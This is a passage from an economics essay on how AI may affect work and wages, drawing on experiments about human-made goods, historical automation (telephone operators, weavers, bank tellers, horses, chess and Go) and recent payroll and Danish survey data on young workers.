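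These percentages measure how much value rarity adds, not which print sold for more. Suppose a common print is worth $10 whether a person or an AI made it. A sole copy would be worth $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if an AI did. But if buyers prefer the look of the AI print and would pay $12 for a common copy, a sole copy would be worth $14.52, slightly more than the human-made one. Rarity also added some value to the AI print, so the owner of a machine could profit by promising to print an image only once.

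Earlier experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász suggest that much of the attraction is exclusivity. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Handmade objects can satisfy this desire for exclusivity, as can other scarce goods such as beach houses.

Opinions favour human work more clearly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many studies in which researchers showed people the same work under different labels. People liked paintings less, and thought them less beautiful, profound and valuable, when the label attributed them to a machine. Similar effects appeared for music and news headlines, and even among people who said they couldn't tell the human and machine works apart.

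The effect depends partly on what people compare the art with. Columbia Business School describes an exercise by Horton and Iyengar in which people valued art 62% less when it was labelled as AI-made. But human-made art gained value from its label only when people saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. If that is right, artists could charge more while buyers have AI-made art in mind, and this advantage could fade once buyers stop comparing the two.

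ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners preferred AI-generated music until they learned that AI had made it. A musician can therefore benefit from listeners' preference for human work only if they believe a person made the music.

People's opinions of AI writing are also a poor guide to what they will pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Partway through, readers rated the story and said how much of their participation payment they would give up to read the ending. Those who saw the AI label rated it less authentic and less evocative, but they were willing to pay as much as the others and spent as long reading. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), 40% of participants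 had said they would pay less for an AI story. The label may not have reduced what they would pay because people partway through a story mainly want to know what happens.

Auctions can test whether people will pay more for human work. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) set out to auction human and AI artworks in a laboratory, after selecting images whose origin people could not reliably guess. They titled the resulting paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. The plan in *Valuing AI Art* (2026), for a larger British auction of art prints and haiku mugs, nevertheless predicted that an AI label would lower bids. Each bidder has £12, and the highest bidder in a group of four pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. The auction is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference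 of about 58p. In July, Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced the researchers' latest working paper, whose title leaves the question open.

The most thorough test, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), involved computer games and 1,025 participants across three studies. In the first study, participants each redesigned three simple games by instructing an AI coding agent, then acted as customers for games designed by others. A second AI model also designed games without human help. Customers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game instead of the basic version, and the rules gave them an incentive to answer honestly.

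Customers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Professionals from creative industries, including game developers, did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. The AI had only one attempt and could not test its game, while the people had three rounds of changes and could play their game between rounds. The AI's games also received higher marks for creativity, where one might have expected the human designers to have an advantage.

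Telling customers who had designed each game made almost no difference to what they would pay. They would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a change that could easily be due to chance. Customers could not tell the two kinds apart without labels. When the games were labeled, they later remembered the designer of 93% of them, so they had noticed the information. Some customers also learned that their money would go to the human designer, which had no detectable effect.

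This is strong evidence against a general willingness to pay more for anything a person has designed. It is weaker evidence about goods whose customers care who made them. In an earlier essay, *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes hearing the band Geese, loving the first track and immediately reading everything he could about its members. Nobody could read up on an anonymous designer whose game they would play for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between makers and customers might have more effect than a label, and they are unsure how far their results apply to star markets such as music and books.

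A portrait painter with loyal customers may therefore have less to fear than someone who designs packaging. But a premium also has to make up for any difference in quality and cost. If a machine-made vase sells for £20 and an equally good handmade one costs £60 in the potter's time and materials, a 44% premium raises the handmade vase's price only to £28.80. To cover those costs, the potter needs customers who will pay three times the machine-made price.

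### Whether spending will shift towards human goods

Even if few customers pay such a premium today, Imas expects more people in rich countries to do so as they become richer. When machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people have money left over, and he thinks they will spend more in what he calls the "relational sector", where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, tailors and live performers. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects demand for these people's work to keep it well above zero.

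Imas draws part of his evidence from current household spending. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest.

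These figures don't separate a desire for human company from a need for human labour. Hospitals employ nurses because no machine can yet do all of a nurse's work, and a rich family may pay for an expensive school mainly to get a child into a good university. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors Imas has in mind, but nobody knows how many would keep their jobs if a machine could do the work equally well. Private tutoring may soon provide an answer, since AI tutors have roughly matched human ones in preparing students for one exam.

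The size of the shift depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. As people become richer, the share of their budgets spent on a good grows if its elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose people earn 100 and spend 20 of it on goods they value for the human involvement, and their income then rises to 1,000.

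| Income elasticity | Spending on human goods | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 126 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 317 | 32% |

The share is 20% × 10^(*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity. An elasticity of 1.2 cannot last forever, because the share would reach 100% once income had grown 3,125-fold. In practice, an hour of a person's time would probably also become more expensive compared with machine-made goods.

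In the first row, workers can earn more even though the share of spending that goes to human goods falls, because the amount spent on them rises more than sixfold. If the same number of people supply these goods and keep the same portion of the revenue, their pay also rises more than sixfold, though average income rises tenfold. If workers who had lost other jobs moved into the sector, each would earn less.

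The starting share matters as much as the elasticity, and 20% may be far too high. The economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of US output, and wages in those industries account for less than 0.6%. If the share started at 0.6%, a tenfold rise in income with an elasticity of 1.2 would raise it to only about 1%. Including teaching and care would raise the starting share, to the extent that people want a human to do them.

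Trammell takes seriously the possibility that human goods could come to dominate the economy, and shows how a mild preference might be enough. One of his formulas for a person's satisfaction is

*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes and *L* the quantity of human goods, which stays fixed because there are only so many people. *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, however many the person has. Human goods can never provide more than 1. In a competitive market, relative prices match the satisfaction people get from one more unit of each good. Keeping *L* at 1, the formula gives these shares:

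| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Most satisfaction they can provide (*N*) | Share of spending on human goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the second row, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly everything on the scarce human goods. In the third, they have just as many goods, but inventors have found new ones that people still want. The taste for human goods is the same in both rows, so the difference between 99% and 1% comes entirely from the new products.

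Trammell thinks the third row is closer to what will happen. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their growing income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of income going to singers is still close to zero. Advanced AI could speed up this kind of invention.

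Suppose income rises tenfold, as in the earlier calculation, but people spend half of it on products that don't exist today. They then have five times their old income to spend on everything else. With an income elasticity of 1.2, human goods would take about 28% of that half, or 14% of all spending, down from 20%. This share would fall even though richer people would still spend a larger share on human goods if the available products stayed the same.

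Substitutes might reduce the share further. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. No competitor had to copy it exactly, because customers had a growing number of other drinks to choose from. Human-run restaurants might lose sales share in the same way, even if every customer agreed that no machine could reproduce their charm. Trammell grants that some human goods may be exceptions. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch far stronger computers, and he finds it hard to imagine football being any different.

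People also have limited time. Wearing a handmade shirt takes no more time than wearing a factory-made one, but an evening spent at the theatre can't be spent on anything else. Trammell argues that if machines offered far better entertainment, some people might turn down a human performance even if it were free, much as few people would now commute by horse. Therapy could be less affected than theatre, because the time a client spends talking is part of the treatment.

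Imas's best answer to the argument about new goods is that people compare themselves with others, so they never have enough status. Trammell thinks status competition could still work against labour in the long run. Rich people can compete by owning companies instead of hiring servants or commissioning portraits. Those who do will tend to accumulate more wealth and control a growing share of spending, so the average preference can shift away from human labour even if no individual's preferences change.

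It is also unclear how strong status demand for human work will be. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary human premium from a Veblen effect, in which people want a good more *because* it is expensive, and notes that nobody has systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods. It cites Cara, an online portfolio site that bans AI-generated work, as a sign that a separate market for human artists may be forming, but there is no evidence yet that Cara's artists can charge more in the long run.

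Imas and Trammell disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Imas asks where jobs and rich people's spending will go as ordinary goods become cheap, while Trammell asks whether workers will keep a large part of total income. In a comment under Imas's essay, someone who is evidently Trammell objects that the labour share also depends on new goods, and that Imas's model leaves them out. That is a fair criticism of any forecast based on what billionaires buy today. What a medieval lord's household bought would have been a poor guide to how an ordinary American spends money now, even though the American is richer in many ways.

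On the evidence so far, human goods could support many well-paid jobs, but relying on them to support most workers would be risky. Trammell also points out that a few top entertainers could receive much of the money. In that case, even a high labour share would do little for the typical worker.

### What work is worth to the people who do it

Workers might value their own part in production even if no customer does. The game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to. Four-fifths were at least moderately proud of their games, and nearly nine in ten at least moderately enjoyed making them. At the beginning of a task, they would have paid 41 cents on average to do it rather than skip it.

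That figure overstates how much they valued the work itself, because anyone who skipped a task also gave up the bonus for the finished game, and customers paid an average of 37 cents for human-designed games. In choices that offered no such payment, about 72% of designers were willing to pay for a personal link to their game, and 81% to have it displayed on a website for other participants.

After watching the AI design a game, designers made more creative and polished games, but felt slightly less proud of them and were willing to pay slightly less to display them. Their enjoyment didn't change measurably. The effects on pride and willingness to pay were only just distinguishable from chance, but the results fit the idea that people enjoy an activity for its own sake and take pride partly in being needed.

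A trial in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh tested something much closer to having a job than an hour spent designing games. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues reported it in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (*American Economic Review*, 2022). They randomly assigned 745 people to a group that received paid work, a group that received roughly the same amount of money each week without working, or a comparison group.

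Work improved people's psychological wellbeing more than money alone did, mostly among men. Money alone had no detectable benefit for wellbeing, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had saved. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

The trial separates the value of work from the value of a wage unusually well because the second group received similar pay. But the refugees had very few other opportunities to work or fill their days, and a job may matter much more to someone in a camp than to someone with hobbies and friends nearby. The offer to work unpaid was also temporary, so it doesn't show that people would give up their wages permanently.

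In a randomized trial in rural Kenya, published in 2016, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found large gains in psychological wellbeing among poor households that received cash with no conditions. The Kenyan families could spend the money on livestock or a better roof, while refugees had fewer ways to improve their lives with it, which may explain some of the difference between the two trials' results. However, the Kenyan recipients generally went on working, so the trial does not show that people are content without an occupation.

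Studies of Swedish lotteries cover a longer period and a rich country. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and reported in 2020 that people who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't. The gain lasted for more than a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. In related research, Swedish winners reduced their earnings from work only modestly.

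The lottery results count against the fear that people can't cope when they no longer need a wage. Most winners kept working, which fits the view that work has some value besides income. But the results can't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed, because the winners could keep their jobs, and their friends and neighbours still had theirs. Someone who stops working when everybody else does might find it easier, with more company during the day, or harder, with fewer useful things left to do.

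None of this gives an employer a reason to pay more. If anything, employers can pay less, because people who enjoy a job will accept lower wages for it, as many musicians do. The print and game experiments are relevant to pay because they measure what customers would pay for someone's work. The refugee trial and the lottery studies are about how people's lives go, which matters more to a government than to a firm.

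A government that intends to support people without jobs could apply the refugee result by offering some of them paid work instead of only a payment. The work would be meant to improve their wellbeing, so the scheme could make sense even if machines produced the same output more cheaply. But about a third of the refugees with jobs were unwilling to keep working without pay, which is a good reason to make such work voluntary.

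## Records of earlier automation

The number of people who would need publicly created jobs depends on what work people can find on their own after a machine takes over their jobs. Census returns and wage records show what happened to telephone operators, hand-loom weavers and bank tellers. People who held a job when it was automated often fared very differently from those who would have taken it up later.

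### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators in most American towns connected telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls through switching equipment at the exchange, and 60% of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1940.

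Similar towns replaced their manual telephone exchanges at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to estimate how automation affected employment. They dated each switch from AT&T's archives and 26,000 newspaper pages, and used census returns from 1910 to 1940 for about 2,850 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of these places had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in those places with changes in similar-sized places that still had manual exchanges. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

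Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 women already working as telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website because many had changed their surnames on marrying. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators over 25 whose town had switched to automatic exchanges were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs. A year after losing them, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 had done neither.

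Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and that of restaurant workers by 0.8. Among those aged 16 to 20, most of the replacement jobs were in restaurants, which paid less.

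The finding that young women's employment didn't fall is not certain. The estimated change is almost zero, but the usual margin of error includes a drop as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The growth in office and restaurant work makes such a drop unlikely. The wage data are weaker and can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Most of the demand for the operators' main skill disappeared, though AT&T still wanted experienced women for long-distance and emergency calls. The country as a whole had a long time to adjust. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work with a technology that dated from the 1880s. When a town lost its operators in 1925, the towns around it still employed theirs, whereas a new AI model can reach every town in the same week.

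### Hand-loom weavers

The British cotton industry automated spinning first. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. No machine could yet weave well, so all the cheap yarn had to be woven by hand, and many former spinners took up hand-looms at home. They prospered for about twenty years, until factory owners brought in the power loom.

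Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reproduce the best available estimates of employment.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Average weekly earnings at the hand-loom fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, though a count of jobs in 1831 would have shown no sign of trouble. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust these earnings with a cost-of-living index by the economic historian Robert Allen and conclude that they more than halved in real terms. Real earnings were down to about a quarter of their level in the best years before 1800. According to a parliamentary committee, a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800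 and 103 pounds around 1820. Many families worked 16 hours a day and still needed parish relief, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*.

The power loom was probably only one cause of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of three hand-looms, they would have been doing only about 15% of the weaving. Weaving was easy to learn, and another 56,000 people had taken it up since 1806, which must also have pushed down pay. The power loom's effect is clearer after 1820. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and a weaving family near Colne in Lancashire that had earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 was earning 12.

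Weavers stayed in the trade partly because they hated factory discipline. At home they had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their children. But most had no better work available. Machines had already taken over much of the spinning, and the factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. *The labour force* (2011), a chapter on the weavers, notes that economic change created their trade and destroyed it within three generations.

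Hand-loom weavers' grandchildren could find work in cotton, since the factories of 1862 employed more people than factories and hand-looms together had in 1831. But factory workers' real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, and *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) recounts that weavers' wages grew sharply compared with other workers' only in the late nineteenth century. By then power looms had removed 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth, but the cheaper cloth sold so well that factories needed more weavers. Employers valued these weavers for a new skill, keeping several looms running at once.

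### Bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite the cash machine. Bessen reports that the number of tellers in an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products.

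By these figures, new branches made up for most of the loss. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. Bessen's figures for the whole country show no fall over the period.

The stability didn't last. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, contrasts the cash machine, which took over one of a teller's tasks, with mobile banking, which removed most of the reasons for visiting a branch. In 2007, 36% of customers banked mainly at branches, and by 2025 only 9% did. The number of American branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics'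 *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035.

Postings for teller jobs have fallen much further than the number of tellers, which suggests that banks are cutting these jobs partly by not replacing people who leave. If so, people looking for teller jobs are losing more than current tellers, the reverse of what happened with telephone operators. National totals don't show what the people banks didn't hire are doing instead.

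Schickling, an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, thinks AI in 2026 is still more like the cash machine than mobile banking. That may be right, but nobody could have predicted from thirty years of steady teller employment how mobile banking would affect the same job.

### Why new work appeared

Automation can lead to more work for people in two ways. It can make a product cheaper, so that sales grow enough to increase the work still done by people, as happened with bank branches and factory cloth. It can also lead firms to invent new tasks, which are central to a theory Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. They argue that when a machine displaces workers, labour becomes more plentiful and cheaper, which gives firms a reason to find new uses for it. In their theory, automation reduces labour's share of income, and new tasks that suit people raise it again.

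The telephone study contains some of the best evidence for this. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs after a switch to dial telephones came in industries that had not employed such workers before. They found little sign that the new telephones themselves had made firms more productive, or that young women had pushed other groups out of those jobs. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were doing kinds of work that had not existed in 1940.

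New tasks may not arrive when people need them. In towns that depended on manufacturing, and during the Great Depression, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the new work. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry needed designers, repairers and clerks, which was too late to help weavers whose incomes had collapsed by 1820.

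A more basic objection is that people got the new tasks because machines couldn't do them. In the cotton industry, displaced spinners could become weavers because weaving was still done by hand. Economists of the time saw this and expected every later machine to displace workers just as painlessly. But when the power loom arrived, displaced weavers couldn't go back to spinning, because machines already did it.

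David Ricardo, the economist behind comparative advantage, changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told Parliament that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he wrote that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work that people do. Restrepo's later model of AGI gives a less bleak result for wages, but in the model inventing a new task no longer helps people in particular, because machines can do it too.

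This objection may matter even if machines don't do everything. Secretaries kept most of their new tasks for decades, but if AI systems learn a new task within a year of its invention, few people will have time to train for it, let alone build a career on it.

### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human labour might become less important and then unnecessary, as farm horses did after tractors were introduced. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology had increased the demand for horses. Railways, for example, brought goods to towns, and horses hauled them from the station. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), report that the number of horses in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 only 3 million were left, so the earlier growth had been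 a poor guide to later demand.

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage had fallen below the cost of the horse's feed. Barnett sees the same danger for people.

Horses had little to offer besides muscle, so there was little other work for them once engines replaced them. People can learn many kinds of work, which was a good reason to reject the comparison between workers and horses while machines replaced only some human abilities. It is a weaker reason if machines can learn the same work faster.

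Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, and this difference will last. They can have income besides wages, and can help elect a government that provides it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely partly on this when they argue that people need not share the horses' fate. But it protects people's incomes rather than their wages, and only where they have property or political power. The weavers had little of either. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. In 1819 troops broke up a rally for reform in Manchester that drew perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the wider vote and legal trade unions, along with new tasks, for the more evenly shared growth that came later.

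Horses have also made a partial recovery. The American Horse Council counted about 6.6 million in the United States in 2023, most of them kept for riding, showing and racing rather than for the haulage that engines took over.

### Chess and Go

Machines now play chess and Go better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any human player. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. Human play still has a purpose because people want more from it than strong moves.

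Chess has grown since machines overtook the best human players. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, twice as many as at the end of 2022, though many accounts are inactive and some people have several. The International Go Federation estimated from a 2016 survey that about 20 million people actively played Go. DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol, but the attraction was a match between a person and a machine whose outcome was uncertain, perhaps for the last time. Spectators now mostly watch games between people, and tournaments treat help from a program as cheating.

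Professional Go players improved after machines surpassed them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or harmed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

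Because a program did the scoring, a professional who memorised the openings it rated highly would appear to have improved even without understanding them. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues offers some evidence that professionals did more than copy. Their moves improved mainly after they could use programs that displayed evaluations and expected continuations, rather than after they had only seen AlphaGo's games. This resembles the classroom trials, in which people learned more from explanations than from answers.

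Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an opponent nobody could defeat. Others have found it easier to go on, but his decision shows that being the best was part of what made the game worthwhile for some of its most devoted players.

Prize money in chess goes to very few players. The 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and the winner, Gukesh Dommaraju, received $1.35 million of it. Earlier that year, eight players competed for three weeks to become the challenger. The one who finished last earned €24,500, before paying for any help with his preparation. About 2,000 people have held the grandmaster title, and probably no more than a few dozen could live comfortably on prizes. In Japan, the winner's prize for the Honinbo, the country's oldest Go title, fell from 28 million yen to 8.5 million in 2024. The sponsor was a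 newspaper company in a shrinking industry, so AI may have had little to do with the cut.

Most other chess professionals depend on teaching, writing or streaming their games online. Their pupils pay for a human coach even though they can use a far stronger chess program for free.

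## Data on jobs, pay and output since 2023

A chess pupil may prefer a human coach to a stronger program, but clerical and programming jobs are closer to the case the output argument describes, in which the buyer mainly wants the result. American payroll records up to June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, show no general loss of such jobs to AI. But young people in the most exposed occupations have done much worse than other young people, and economists disagree about how much of the difference AI caused.

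### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to language models and divides them into fifths.

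Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. These occupations include software development and customer service. In the other three fifths, the number grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

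Firms made this adjustment mainly by hiring fewer young people, which left fewer openings for those looking for a first job. Young workers who already had jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base salaries hardly diverged, but these figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

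The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on people's requests to Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but showed no similar pattern where they mostly worked with the model. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in the occupations where people mostly worked with it.

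Interest rates are another possible explanation for the gap, because they started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of higher borrowing costs on software companies.

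Over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, later corrected, seems to explain little of the gap, since leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result and leaving out technology firms shrinks the gap only slightly. Over-hiring across exposed jobs in general is harder to dismiss. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth, and it has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, but the other 17 took exposed workers well below their relative position before the pandemic, which a simple correction would not do.

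The strongest objection is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates could look like an effect of AI. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18% to 9%, and the evidence that it differs from zero becomes weak. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic might explain this. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for the share of graduates may also remove part of AI's real effect.

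The 19% is also not a figure for the whole country. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at small new businesses, which the ADP data would miss because it covers a fixed set of mostly larger firms.

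### Danish firms that did and didn't adopt AI

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, the firms that use it most should have cut that hiring most. Researchers can't check this in ADP's records, because the firms are anonymous and can't be matched to data on their AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, made this comparison in Denmark. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

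Researchers compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without that encouragement, but they had already earned more before the release. After adjusting for this, the researchers found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. They found no gain even among people who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day.

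Young people's employment also fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces that adopted chatbots could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs.

About 85% of chatbot users said they had spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, roughly one user in six had taken on entirely new tasks. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that people used AI properly. Some of this work fell to people who had never used a chatbot, such as teachers trying to spot homework written by AI. Checking became a larger part of these jobs, as some economic models predict, but it brought no measurable rise in pay.

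Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them learn a new job, but people often change occupation because the new job pays more, so this figure doesn't show how much chatbots contributed.

The Danish study's main weakness is that it compares chatbot users with non-users, so it can miss anything that affects both. A firm might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work in two years, whether or not its staff use chatbots today. It might also lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. This is only modestly reassuring about hiring, because the survey covered people with jobs and so left out graduates who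 hadn't found one.

Their data also end in December 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks came into wide use. But timing can't explain the whole difference from the American results, because about two-thirds of the gap in the ADP data had opened by 2024. The Danish study is good evidence against the simplest account, in which firms stop hiring juniors soon after giving their staff chatbots. It doesn't rule out less direct effects of AI on young workers, or causes unrelated to AI.

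### Other employment studies, and freelancers

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes two other American studies that point in different directions. Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, find that employment rose more in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker, a researcher at the Census Bureau, finds that exposed industries hired fewer people early in their careers after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have started earlier. Both findings could be correct, since a growing sector can still hire fewer beginners.

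Two further studies qualify the findings from the ADP records. Hyman and colleagues, using Californian unemployment insurance claims, report suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so firms may be cutting existing staff as well as hiring less. Lambert and Schindler find that the spread of remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior jobs, but the link remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to payroll data. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

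Freelancers should feel a change sooner than employees, because a client can stop commissioning work without dismissing anyone. For *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues studied job postings on a large freelancing platform. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% compared with the earlier trend. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

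This is stronger evidence of replacement than a slowdown in general hiring, because it separates the kinds of work that ChatGPT could do from those it couldn't. But postings on one platform don't show what happened to freelancers' total income. A translator might have lost short jobs there and kept her regular clients elsewhere. The result also depends on how well the earlier trend predicts what demand would have been without ChatGPT.

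### What agents can do, and how much firms use them

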